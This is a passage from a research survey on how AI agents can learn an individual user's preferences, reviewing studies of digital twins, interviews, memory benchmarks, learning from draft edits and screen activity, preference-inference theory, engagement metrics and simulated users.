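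People who know someone well can be overconfident too. In *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019) studied 90 pairs of spouses, siblings, or parents and children. Each person predicted the other's preferences about medical care. On average, they rated their confidence in deciding for each other at 3.35 out of 4, but they were right only 47% of the time about how far the other would want the family involved in a decision, and 52% of the time about which outcomes the other would find acceptable. When they ranked statements about the end of life as they thought their relative would, their predictions were closer to their own rankings (a correlation of 0.68) than to their relative's (0.42). Low accuracy on value-laden questions may therefore reflect how hard it is for anyone to predict such choices.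 Su and Liu did not test whether participants' friends could have done better than GPT-5.

If an agent checks every decision with the user, the user might as well make them all. An agent has the strongest reason to ask when two things the user cares about favour different options and the choice is hard to undo. For example, it has good reason to ask Ana before giving up her seat beside her colleague, even if the fare is the same, but little reason to ask her to choose between two similar aisle seats.

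*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) argues for developing language models that predict which treatment an unconscious or otherwise incapacitated patient would have wanted. It cites a prototype by other researchers that was right up to 70.6% of the time, about as often as human surrogates or slightly more. This figure alone does not show how much the prototype learned about individuals. But when nobody can ask the patient, the fair comparison is with a relative's guess, and a prediction can be worth having even if it is often wrong.

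Earp and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Ballantyne and Style to use such predictions while the patient is still well. The model would draft the patient's instructions for future care, and the patient would correct them. Before Ana boards a long flight, an agent could similarly list the decisions that might come up while she is out of reach and ask what she would want. Leaving the answers blank would be safer than filling them in for her, since people often fail to correct a wrong record of their views.

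## Interviews about a single subject

The interviews about values rarely covered the situations in the dilemmas. An interviewer who knows what subject the model will have to predict judgements about can ask about that subject instead. For example, a company that wants to know how people will react to its advertisements can interview them about its products.

### Windows and doors

In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 317 homeowners about replacing windows and doors. The questions covered what had made them think about it, how they chose or were choosing, which brands they knew, and what they thought of one company.

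The researchers randomly assigned 293 of the participants to one of two kinds of interview. In one, GPT-5.1 asked questions aloud and followed up on the answers. In the other, people heard fixed questions on the same topics and recorded a single answer to each. The researchers separately recruited another 24 people for interviews with professional interviewers. They kept this group small because a professional interview cost about five times as much and they wanted to spend roughly $5,000 on each method.

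| | AI interviewer | Fixed questions | Professional interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 139 | 154 | 24 |
| Minutes the participant spoke | 8.1 | 4.3 | 11.3 |
| Words the participant spoke | 952 | 609 | 1,404 |
| Different customer needs found | 238 | 188 | 109 |
| Needs found in 24 interviews, on average | 112 | 76 | 109 |
| Cost per need | $19 | $27 | $36 |

A customer need here is a benefit the customer wants, such as confidence that new windows will lower the energy bills. GPT-4o listed the needs in each transcript, and a program merged many of the similar ones, but not all. "Cost-efficient window and door replacements" and "Desire for a cost-effective solution for window replacement" count as two needs, so the totals partly reflect different wordings of the same need. But the AI interviews also covered more of the planned themes than the fixed questions did in three of the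 four parts of the interview, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

### Reactions to real advertisements

All participants then saw two mailers, two television commercials and two sets of three claims, all of which the company had supplied and none of which had come up in the interviews. They rated each mailer and commercial from 1 to 5 on five statements, such as whether it grabbed their attention. They ranked one set of claims by how attractive they were and the other by how worrying.

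Deng and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which can process images and video, to build twins of the 293 people in the first two groups. One version of each twin had only background facts. The full version also had the person's interview and answers to 34 questions about traits such as price consciousness.

| | Fixed questions: background only | Fixed questions: full twin | AI interviewer: background only | AI interviewer: full twin |
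|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ratings | 0.726 | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.743 |
| Rank correlation for claims | 0.260 | 0.344 | 0.314 | 0.345 |
| Similarity of explanations | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.723 | 0.744 |

The accuracy of ratings is the distance measure, so 0.743 means that the full twins were off by about one point on the five-point scale. For each set of three claims, the rank correlation is

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / 3

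A value of 0.345 means a twin put two claims in the same order as the person about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The last row shows how close the twin's written explanation is in meaning to the person's, with a maximum score of 1.

The longer AI interviews therefore gave no measurable advantage over the fixed questions, just as Su and Liu found for follow-up questions on dilemmas. Deng and colleagues conclude that the subject of the questions matters more than whether they adapt to the answers. However, adaptive interviews could have been somewhat better without the study detecting it. The reported spread of scores implies a margin of error of about 0.02 on the difference in ratings accuracy, which is larger than the gain over background facts.

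With fixed questions, the gains over background facts were statistically significant for ratings, rankings and the similarity of explanations. With the AI interviewer, only the gain in the similarity of explanations was significant (p = 0.086 for ratings and p = 0.21 for rankings). The gains in the two groups did not differ significantly, however, so these results do not show that the AI interviews added less. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, the gains for ratings and rankings were significant in both groups. That test left out the commercials because GPT-5-mini cannot process video.

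It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the interviews, since the full twins had the 34 trait questions as well. On the other hand, the simpler twins already had some information about the subject, because the background facts included a short description of the person's own window or door project, with its cost and any problems. An interview might have added more if the background facts had covered only age, income and education.

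The full twins were much better at telling people apart than the accuracy figures suggest. Deng and colleagues also calculated a rank correlation across people for each rating question. It rose from 0.02 to 0.20 with fixed questions and from 0.03 to 0.20 with the AI interviewer. These figures may overstate the twins' performance because they leave out eight of the 20 questions, which had too little variation for a reliable correlation.

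The gain in ratings accuracy, 0.012 to 0.016, is small but larger than the 0.002 that Peng and colleagues found when they added hundreds of survey answers to demographics. An interview on the right subject seems to help a little. Deng and colleagues do not report how accurate it would be to predict the average rating for everyone, a baseline that has beaten twins in several other datasets.

### Two sources of error

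Deng and colleagues considered two reasons a twin might be wrong. The interview might not have contained what the person later relied on, or the twin might have reasoned differently from the person. To measure these, they had GPT-4o-mini read the explanations that people and twins gave for their responses. On scales from 0 to 4, it scored how much of the person's explanation it could trace to the interview and how closely the twin's explanation matched the person's.

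Higher scores for traceability and for matching reasoning were both associated with better predictions. Among the twins from AI interviews, each extra point for traceability was associated with 0.029 higher ratings accuracy and 0.117 higher rank correlation. Each extra point for matching reasoning was associated with almost three times as much improvement, with 0.085 higher accuracy and 0.338 higher correlation.

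The result for reasoning is hard to interpret because the prompt required each twin to give its ratings or ranking before its explanation. A twin that guessed the right claim would then defend it with reasons that resembled the person's. Good reasoning may produce accurate predictions, but lucky guesses would produce the same result.

One example shows how the two kinds of error can overlap. A participant had replaced two windows because their frames had rotted. The twin ranked a claim about 30 years of durability first, explaining that "at this stage in my life, I want things that last". The participant, who was 72, cared little whether the windows would last another 30 years and ranked a claim about reducing drafts first because the benefit would be immediate. The twin had considered the right fact, the participant's age, but drew the opposite conclusion from it. Nothing in the quoted part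 of the interview indicated which conclusion was correct.

The twins also sounded more analytical than the people. On a scale from 0 for a gut reaction to 4 for careful deliberation, people's explanations of the mailers averaged 1.31 and the twins' 2.18. About 15% of the reasons people gave were direct reactions to what they saw or heard, such as the handwriting on a mailer, compared with 3% of the twins' reasons. This difference in style predicted errors only for the claims, where people and twins were most alike in style. It did not predict errors for mailers or commercials, even though an interview about past decisions reveals little about gut reactions.

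### One response to a similar item

For the 139 people with AI interviews, Deng and colleagues then gave the twins information more relevant to each prediction. For example, a twin predicting a person's response to one mailer also received that person's ratings of the other mailer and their comments on it. In a final test, the twin received the person's explanation of the response it had to predict.

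| What the twin had | Accuracy of ratings | Average error (points out of 5) | Rank correlation for claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background facts | 0.731 | 1.08 | 0.314 |
| Plus the interview and trait questions | 0.743 | 1.03 | 0.345 |
| Plus the response to one similar item | 0.787 | 0.85 | 0.370 |
| Plus the person's explanation of the target response | 0.815 | 0.74 | 0.611 |

One similar response raised ratings accuracy by 0.044, more than three times as much as the interview and the trait questions together. Its effect on rankings was small and not statistically significant. Deng and colleagues suggest that a past response shows how generously someone rates things in general, which helps predict their next rating but not which of three claims they will prefer.

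The study did not test whether the twin still needed the interview once it had the person's response to the first mailer, or whether copying the person's ratings of that mailer would have worked just as well. Participants also rated both mailers in the same session, which may have made their answers more alike.

Deng and colleagues take the errors that remained in the final test as a sign that individual responses are hard to predict. Part of the reason may be that the explanations were incomplete. For the claims, people mainly explained their first choice. A twin that always identified the first choice and guessed the order of the other two would average 2/3, or 0.667, so 0.611 is not far from what the explanations could support. For the mailers and commercials, people said what stood out and what could be better, which may not reveal whether they gave a 3 or a 4.

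### Products nobody had used

Interviews about a single subject helped less in a study of office workers. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed 51 people about how they work with documents, recording an average of about 43 minutes of speech from each. Within a day, participants rated four ideas for AI tools, including one that would turn documents into interactive audio. They rated the same ideas again three days later.

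GPT-4o matched 30.0% of a person's ratings exactly when it used the most relevant parts of their interview. It matched 25.9% with only facts about the person's background and job, and 25.6% with no information. People matched 44.6% of their own ratings three days later. Wang and Siu found no significant differences between the three kinds of agent on measures of error, agreement and correlation.

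The interviews did make the agents more realistic as a group. Without any information, the model gave almost every statement a 6 out of 7. With interviews, its ratings were distributed much like the participants' and included some low ones, but they often didn't match the ratings of the individual participants. The agents were also still less critical than the participants. About 30% of participants rejected the audio tool outright, while only one of the 51 agents was comparably dismissive. An interview about current work habits might not reveal some relevant preferences, such as one participant's comment that he was "not a big audiobook guy".

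Participants were themselves inconsistent, which suggests that many had no settled view of a tool they had never tried. Someone who has replaced windows has already made decisions about price and quality that an interviewer can ask about. The two studies also used different models and gave them the interview in different ways, so the interview's subject may not explain all of the difference in results.

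### Taste in photographs

A more striking result comes from Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*. They had 30 people in their twenties rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5, in half-point steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then interviewed each person in a text chat, with 35 questions about the images they liked, the feelings and physical reactions images gave them, and their tastes in general. The system learned from 255 of the person's ratings and had to predict the other 45:

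1. A neural network learned how people on average rated a large collection of photographs, then adjusted to the individual's ratings.
2. Claude read an analysis of the interview, looked at photographs for which a trial model had made large errors, and described features that might explain them.
3. Another language model scored each photograph on how well each description applied to it.
4. A statistical model combined these scores with the network's prediction.

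For comparison, each participant also tried to predict the ratings of five others, after studying the same 255 ratings and a summary of the interview. More than two weeks after rating the photographs, participants rated the 45 test photographs again. Abe and colleagues counted for how many of the 30 people each method had a smaller average error than the best of the five human predictors:

| Method | People for whom it beat the best human predictor |
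|---|---|
| The full system, with the interview | 22 |
| The neural network alone | 22 |
| GPT-5, given 12 sample ratings | 16 |
| The person's own later ratings | 14 |
| The average rating of the other participants | 8 |

Human predictors tended to guess too close to their own ratings. For example, if they liked a photograph more than the other person did, they usually guessed too high. The system's predictions were also closer, on average, to people's original ratings than those people's own later ratings were. A model can do this without deep insight into their taste, because people's second ratings also contain errors.

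The interview contributed very little to this success. Without any interview, the network's average error was 0.561 points. The full system's was 0.549 with the interview and 0.552 without it. Abe and colleagues conclude that the interview played a crucial role because the full system's improvement over the network was statistically significant only with it. But the full system's two errors differed by only 0.003 points, and the significance tests compared each version with the network, not the two versions with each other.

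Their other results give even less support to the interview. They tried ten ways of carrying out the final step, each with and without the interview. Including it increased the error in eight cases, reduced it in one, and left it unchanged to three decimal places in the other.

The system seemed most useful for photographs that people loved. For the 59 that received a 5, its error was on average 21% smaller than the network's. This comparison was also with the network alone, so it does not show that the interview caused the improvement.

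Participants agreed strongly that the experiment had helped them understand their own taste, and gave an average rating of 5.5 out of 7 when asked whether the AI understood it well. An agent's users may likewise feel understood after a good conversation, even if it did not improve the agent's predictions.

### Past ratings and shared taste

The photograph and window studies conflict less than they first appear to. The system that outperformed people had 255 past ratings of the same kind as the ones it had to predict, while the homeowners' twins had none until the researchers added one. In both studies, past responses helped far more than conversation. Also, only the photograph study compared its system with human predictors, who might have done worse than the twins in the window study too.

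People also agree a good deal about photographs. Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026), in *Undertone*, measured how much a person's own ratings add to what a model can learn from other people. Their method uses existing AI models to describe each image in numbers, learns from many raters how tastes usually vary, and then adjusts its predictions to the individual. They tested it on the collection that Abe and colleagues had used and on a collection of artworks. The scores are correlations between the predicted and actual order of one person's ratings:

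| Ratings the method learned from | Photographs | Photographs, people with unusual taste | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's only | 0.640 | 0.457 | 0.421 |
| Other people's and 10 of the person's own | 0.648 | 0.473 | 0.532 |
| Other people's and 100 of the person's own | 0.676 | 0.524 | 0.627 |
| 10 of the person's own only | 0.325 | 0.246 | 0.265 |
| 100 of the person's own only | 0.606 | 0.464 | 0.554 |

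The method predicted most people's taste in photographs almost as well with no ratings from the person as with ten. For artworks, where tastes differ more, ten ratings raised the correlation from 0.421 to 0.532. Without data from other people, ten ratings were nearly useless because they are too few to work out someone's taste. A language model already has some general knowledge of how people react, which may be why a single response could help the twins of homeowners.

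Jadhav and colleagues warn that their method pulls predictions towards the majority's taste, so it works worst for people who resemble nobody in the data.

An agent booking a hotel for Ana could show her a few real rooms and ask her to rate them, which would take less time than interviewing her about travel. If she gives every room an 8, the agent learns that she rates generously, but not which room to book. It should therefore ask her to choose between rooms that other travellers disagree about, such as a plain one near the station and a charming one up four flights of stairs.

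## Learning from continued use

An agent that has booked twenty trips for Ana has evidence that no intake interview could provide: their earlier conversations, the changes she made to its drafts and, if she allows it, a record of what she does on her computer. Providing it takes no extra time. But she produced it while doing something else, so the agent has to work out which parts reflect her preferences and whether those preferences still apply.

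### Remembered conversations

Suppose Ana tells an assistant that she dislikes jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. A good answer would leave out the jazz clubs that an ordinary list of attractions would include. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark built from 1,000 pairs of preferences and questions like this. Unrelated conversation from real chatbot logs separates each preference from its question. After ten turns of it, most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time.

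The models had often retained the preferences they failed to follow. On questions about restaurants, OpenAI's o1-preview followed the preference 50% of the time after ten turns and 14% after 300. When Zhao and colleagues added a sentence reminding it to consider the user's preferences, it reached 98% in both cases. The reminder raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7% to 91% after ten turns but did not help after 300. These models date from 2024. The usual answer to each question would also have been wrong, so the scores do not measure how often an assistant ignores preferences in ordinary use.

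The PersonaMem benchmarks test whether models can keep up with preferences that change. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, which gave models up to 60 chatbot conversations for each of 20 invented people. The models then had to pick the most suitable of four replies. The best models were right about 52% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On average, the 15 models tested were right 72% of the time when they had to recall why a preference had changed, but only about 36% when they had to apply what they knew to a new kind of situation.

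Some of those new situations have no obvious right answer. In one example, a user likes her yoga class because it has a fixed weekly schedule. When she says she has no time to cook, the reply counted as correct is to suggest weekly meal deliveries. But a real person might want a fixed time for yoga and still hate planning her dinners a week ahead.

The second version, *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), made the preferences harder to find by having users reveal most of them in passing, for instance in an email they wanted the chatbot to polish. OpenAI's models were right 48.9% of the time when a preference fitted the stereotype of someone with the user's background, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. The models were therefore relying partly on what similar people tend to like. Their accuracy fell to 17.5% when they had to distinguish someone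 else's preferences from the user's own.

An agent cannot reread years of conversation before every task, so many systems keep a short written memory. The one in PersonaMem-v2 works through the history in parts:

new memory = model(old memory, next part of the history)

Each part has up to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the memory never exceeds 2,048 tokens. The model answers the final question from the memory alone. Training rewards correct answers, so the model learns to keep details likely to matter later. A small model trained this way answered 55.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat with the full conversations. However, the small model was also trained on 18,000 similar questions, so the memory may explain little of its lead.

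*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026), the most recent version, adds activity on social media, a calendar and conversations with AI companions. It starts from more than a million real interactions with social media posts. To protect privacy, each of the 200 users is a mixture resampled from a pool of about ten real people. GPT-5.5 wrote the users' personalities, messages and conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall score, 53.7%, when it searched the user's files. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4% when it read the whole history and 49.4% with a short written memory. Stronger models have come out since.

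The overall score combines very different tasks. Systems scored 73% to 78% on following a user's instruction to show more or less of a topic, but only 8% to 13% on noticing that a user was about to make a mistake, such as asking about trains to Newark when the calendar shows a flight from JFK.

One task checked predictions against real behaviour. The system ranked 16 posts, one of which the user went on to engage with. It scored 1 for ranking that post first, less for second to fifth, and 0 for anything lower. The best system averaged 0.35, compared with about 0.18 for a random order, so the systems had learned something. Each user was a mixture of ten people, however, and may have been harder to predict than any one of them.

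Memories also go out of date. GPT-5.5 with a written memory still relied on a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, in about a quarter of cases after that interest had ended. It did so in about half of cases with Mem0, a commercial program that stores separate facts and looks up the ones most similar to the question. A fact about cruises is similar to a question about holidays whether or not the cruise is over. *DynamicMem* (2026), another recent benchmark, tests for this by asking about the same habits at five points in time and gives credit only if the system has replaced the old answer.

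### Asking before the answer matters

Memory does not help an agent with preferences that the user never mentioned. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask about preferences that they do not need yet. Each of 20 simulated users had 11 to 19 hidden standing preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The agent first helped the user with about 28 everyday tasks and could ask the user anything. Then the user went offline, and the agent had to make decisions that each depended on one of the preferences, such as whether to accept an invitation to a crowded event.

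| What the agent had | Correct decisions (range across eight models) |
|---|---|
| No instruction about asking | 15.0–23.7% |
| A suggestion to ask about lasting preferences | 13.3–32.0% |
| An instruction to ask one such question per task | 18.2–32.1% |
| The relevant preference, supplied directly | 82.5–96.7% |

The agents could nearly always act on a preference once they had it. With only the suggestion, six of the eight models asked fewer than one question every seven tasks. With the instruction, seven of the eight asked roughly one question per task, but at most about a tenth of those questions uncovered a hidden preference. No model recovered more than 15.5% of the difference between the first and last rows.

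The agents might do better with real users than they did in this test. Wu and colleagues kept only decisions that an agent without the preference would usually get wrong, so the scores in the first row were bound to be low. The simulated users also had no views beyond their hidden preferences. If an agent asked Ana whether she minds sharing a taxi, she would probably give an answer that would be useful later, but a simulated user with no preference about taxis would deflect the question, and the benchmark would count it as a miss.

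The result still points to a weakness in agents that work only from memory. If Ana never has reason to mention that she won't fly after dark, her agent will learn this only after it books her a night flight. Choosing the right question is hard, but a natural time to ask is when the subject has just come up. After booking a morning flight, for example, the agent could ask whether she always avoids flying at certain times of day.

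### Preferences in the wrong task

An agent can also remember a preference correctly but apply it where it does not belong. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models memories of a user's private life and then a professional task. In one case, the memories showed an impatient person who skims novels, and the task was to merge a large product catalogue. When the agent chose settings for the merging software, the memories pushed it towards a quick check of the data instead of a thorough one.

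Across 105 such scenarios and eight models, between 38% and 83% of the critical settings changed for the worse when the memories expressed a trait like impatience or thrift, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. These are worst cases, because Dabas and colleagues had a language model rewrite each scenario up to four times to make the effect as large as possible. Part of the effect came from wording that the memories and scenarios shared. When they moved the memories to scenarios that shared no words with them, the effect was 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

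They also searched 6,062 publicly listed tools for settings that could drift in this way, and flagged 10% of the tools. In a sample, they caused drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones.

Three widely used memory programs did not prevent the problem. They often dropped the personal context when they stored a preference, so a habit from someone's private life became a general instruction. Neither warnings in the prompt nor filters for irrelevant memories solved the problem completely. An agent should at least record where a preference came from. An agent that records that Ana "takes the cheapest seat on her own holidays" is less likely to buy the cheapest insurance for her business trips than one that records that she "prefers the cheapest option".

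In conversation, the same error can embarrass the user. PersonaMem-v3 includes users going through a divorce, an illness or another sensitive event, and tests whether the assistant mentions it unprompted. Gemini 3.5 Flash revealed private information in 36.6% of these cases when it read the full history, but in only 6.5% when it worked from a written memory. GPT-5.5's combined score on three tests of such restraint, however, fell from 75.4% with the full history to 71.0% with a memory. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 treats anything in the memory as safe to use.

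### Edits to drafts

Xu and colleagues count corrections among the explicit signals a user gives. If Ana rewrites an email that her agent drafted, she shows it a version she prefers, and she would have made the changes anyway. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), Ge Gao and colleagues call this setting PRELUDE. The agent's aim is to reduce the total cost of editing, which they measure by how many tokens the user adds, removes or replaces. Their method, CIPHER, keeps a list of past tasks, each with a description of what the user seemed to want:

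1. For a new task, it finds the most similar past tasks and combines their descriptions into one.
2. A language model writes a draft that follows the combined description.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edits are small, the method stores the description it used. Otherwise, a language model compares the draft with the edited version and writes a new description.

The language model does not change, and the user can read the descriptions and correct them. Gao and colleagues tested the method on 200 documents to summarise and 200 emails to write, with GPT-4 playing the user. Compared with an agent that learned nothing, CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The simulated users had unusual tastes, such as wanting news summaries written for young children, so the agent could hardly have guessed them from what people in general like.

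GPT-4 edited every draft according to a fixed preference, which real people do not do. If Ana shortens a message to a hotel, she may like short messages, or she may think that this hotel's staff read little English. If she is in a hurry, she may also send a draft she dislikes without editing it. CIPHER would treat the lack of edits as approval and reinforce the wrong description. The choice blindness experiments also suggest caution, because people often fail to correct a wrong account of their own views.

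Later methods learn more from the same evidence. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), by Stéphane Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, presents a method that repeatedly refines each description and checks it against several samples of the user's writing. The researchers report that it improved the agent's writing by 33% over CIPHER. Dipendra Misra and colleagues, who include two of CIPHER's developers, point out that an edit can train a model in three ways. The model can imitate the edited version, learn to prefer it to the draft, and use the amount of editing as a measure of how bad the draft was. They found that combining the three worked better than using any one alone. Both studies build on the summaries and emails of the original test.

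### Watching the screen

Much of what Ana does on her computer never reaches her agent as a request or a correction. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a program that learns from everything on the user's screen. It keeps a list of statements about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 10:

1. **Observe:** one model turns screenshots into text, and a filter removes what the user would probably not want recorded.
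2. **Propose:** a language model writes statements that might explain what it sees, with its reasons and its confidence.
3. **Retrieve:** the program looks up earlier statements on the same subject.
4. **Revise:** the language model rewrites the statements and their confidence to fit the old and new evidence together.

In an example based on the lead researcher, the program first recorded, with a confidence of 6, that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing. After the user sent recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the program revised the statement to say that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, with a confidence of 10.

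Eighteen people let the program read their last 200 emails and then judged whether a sample of its statements was true. Five others let it watch their screens for five days. Shaikh and colleagues measured the program's confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. The last column gives the score for assigning every statement the same confidence, equal to the overall share that were true:

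| | Statements judged true | Brier score | Brier score with the same confidence for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails (18 people) | 76% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Screens (5 people) | 79% | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The program's confidence was barely more informative than a constant for emails and worse than a constant for screens, although Shaikh and colleagues describe it as well calibrated in both studies. A confidence of 0.5 for every statement would give a Brier score of 0.25. The errors came mainly from too little confidence in true statements, which is safer than too much confidence in false ones. In the email study, every statement with a confidence of 10 was correct.

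The share of true statements is also hard to interpret, because a statement can be true of almost everyone. For example, one participant accepted the statement that they value their privacy. In a 1949 study, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same vague personality description, and on average they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. One check would be to show participants some statements written about other people and see how many they accept as true of themselves. Shaikh and colleagues compared their program with a version that could not look up or revise earlier statements. The limited version's statements were true almost as often (74%), but participants preferred the full program's, so a statement's usefulness depends on more than whether it is true.

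The program made some errors because it treated whatever appeared on the screen as evidence about the user. One participant found that it had based a fairly confident statement about their interests on a phishing email. An advertiser could exploit this weakness.

The program also powered an assistant that offered help without being asked. It interrupted the user if

P > cost of a useless interruption / (benefit + cost of a useless interruption + cost of staying silent)

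where P is the probability that the suggestion would be useful, and the cost of staying silent applies only when it would have been. If those two costs are 2 and 1 and the benefit is 3, the assistant speaks up when P is above 1/3. A language model estimated all four numbers. The five participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7, and two wanted to keep using the assistant.

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, a 2026 follow-up by Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, compared a model's predictions with what people did next. The researchers recorded a month of phone use by 20 people, about 1,800 hours. The model reasons about what the user is doing, looks up its earlier reasoning about similar moments, and predicts the next several actions. It learns from how closely its predictions match what the user then does. A language model scored the similarity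 between predicted and actual actions from 0 to 1, and 17.1% of predictions scored at least 0.5. Among the most confident predictions, 26% did. The average score was 39% higher than that of the best method without such training.

An agent could use these predictions to have the right document ready. But predicting that someone will do something is not enough reason to help them do it. In one of the researchers' examples, a user snoozes the alarm three times. The model might correctly predict a fourth snooze, but the user might want help getting up rather than sleeping longer.

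### Two explanations for the same bookings

Suppose an agent has watched Ana choose between nonstop and one-stop flights for years. She takes the nonstop whenever it costs up to $80 more, and never when it costs more than that. At least two explanations fit:

| What a nonstop is worth to Ana | How much of that she takes into account when booking | The most she will pay |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | All of it | $80 |
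| $200 | 40%, because the tiring journey is still weeks away | $80 |

Both explanations predict all her choices at every price, so the agent cannot learn which is correct from more bookings of this kind. But if the nonstop costs $120 more, the agent should book the one-stop if the first explanation is correct and the nonstop if the second is.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe a person by a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into behaviour, mistakes included. Many pairs of goal and planner fit any given behaviour perfectly. For example, Ana might want exactly what she books and choose without error, or she might want the opposite and always choose the worst option by her own standards.

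Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the second of these, though it sounds absurd. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the explanation hardly any longer. The claim that Ana wants whatever she does is also about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account of her goals and mistakes is complicated, so a preference for simplicity would tend to favour the wrong explanation.

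The same ambiguity arose when the program captured screenshots of its developer browsing ice cream recipes. It inferred that the recipes were a distraction, which treats the browsing as a mistake. He might equally have wanted a break, and the screenshots would have looked the same.

### Engagement

Companies that run social media feeds often assume that people want whatever they spend time on. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan analyse this assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side may lead the user to view the next one, whether or not the reflective side considers it worthwhile.

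Engagement and welfare can move in opposite directions. Suppose Ana values the first travel video of the evening at 5 and later ones at nothing, and every video takes time she values at 1. If impulse leads her to watch another video half the time, she watches two on average, for a net benefit of 5 − 2 = 3. If the company then makes the videos harder to resist, so that she continues 90% of the time, she watches ten on average and her net benefit falls to 5 − 10 = −5. Her viewing time has risen fivefold, but she would have been better off not opening the app. She may eventually realise this and delete it, but until then the company can mistake her extra viewing for success.

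*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025) offers some evidence of this in practice. Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about posts from their own feeds, and the users did not prefer the political posts that the site's engagement-based algorithm had picked for them. An agent that learned from how often Ana accepts its suggestions could go wrong in the same way, by getting better at making offers she finds hard to refuse.

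### Narrowing the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to learn what people want, an observer needs assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and cannot get those assumptions from the behaviour itself. They do not conclude that learning what people want is impossible, and people do it all the time.

Many such assumptions are reasonable. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman assumed that people sometimes have false beliefs and give too much weight to immediate pleasures. In one example, someone walking to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in. An observer who assumes perfect choices would have trouble explaining the route, since another doughnut shop was closer, but one who allows for temptation can infer that the person had wanted to go to the café. People who judged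 the same examples reasoned much like the second observer.

PersonaMem-v3 relies on an assumption of this kind. Almost two thirds of the recorded interactions were skipped posts, and users might skip a post because they dislike it or just because they're busy. Jiang and colleagues therefore ignored single skips and inferred a dislike only when a user skipped many similar posts in a short time. This removes much of the noise, but it doesn't help with posts that users watch and then regret watching.

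For Ana's flights, a useful assumption is that she neglects the tiring journey only when she has to pay now. The agent could then ask her in January, before she has a fare to pay, to set a limit for the whole year on how much extra she will pay for a nonstop. She should still set it at about $80 if a nonstop is worth $80 to her, and much higher if it is worth $200. The agent would also have to assume that her January rule reflects what she wants better than her bookings do, which is a judgment about her welfare that no record of her behaviour can confirm.

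After a few one-stop trips, the agent could also tell her what each nonstop would have cost and ask which flight she wishes she had taken. Her answers will contain errors too, since she may be tired that day or forget how she felt about the money, but they are unlikely to be the same errors she makes when a fare is on the screen. If her bookings, her January rule and her later answers all suggest about $80, the agent has good reason to use that figure. If she keeps booking the one-stop and wishing she hadn't, the agent should tell her both facts before the next booking and ask whether she wants it to hold her to the nonstop.

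## Simulated users standing in for real ones

In several of the tests described so far, a language model played the user. Whether the results apply to real users depends on how closely the simulators resemble them. Several studies have checked this by giving the same tasks to simulated and real users.

### How a simulator works

A typical simulator has a hidden profile of what the user wants, rules for what it may reveal, and a formula that scores the agent's result against the profile. In Drossman and colleagues' study of school start times, the profile was itself a formula:

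utility = w₁ × start time + w₂ × crowding + w₃ × disruption

The three weights add up to 1. The start time of the stakeholder's own school scores 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how close it is to the time they prefer. Crowding scores 1 if the number of students starting at the busiest time is within the stakeholder's limit, and 0 otherwise. Disruption scores 1 if the average change in start times across the district is within the stakeholder's limit, and 0 otherwise.

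Suppose a parent gives start time a weight of 0.5, crowding 0.2 and disruption 0.3, and wants the latest start, 9:30. The agent proposes a schedule with an 8:40 start that meets the crowding limit but not the disruption limit. Its utility is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.45. If every schedule with a 9:30 start breaks the disruption limit, the best available schedule starts at 8:40 and meets both limits, for a utility of 0.75. The agent therefore scores 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60.

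The language model playing the parent has this formula in its prompt, along with instructions never to state the numbers.

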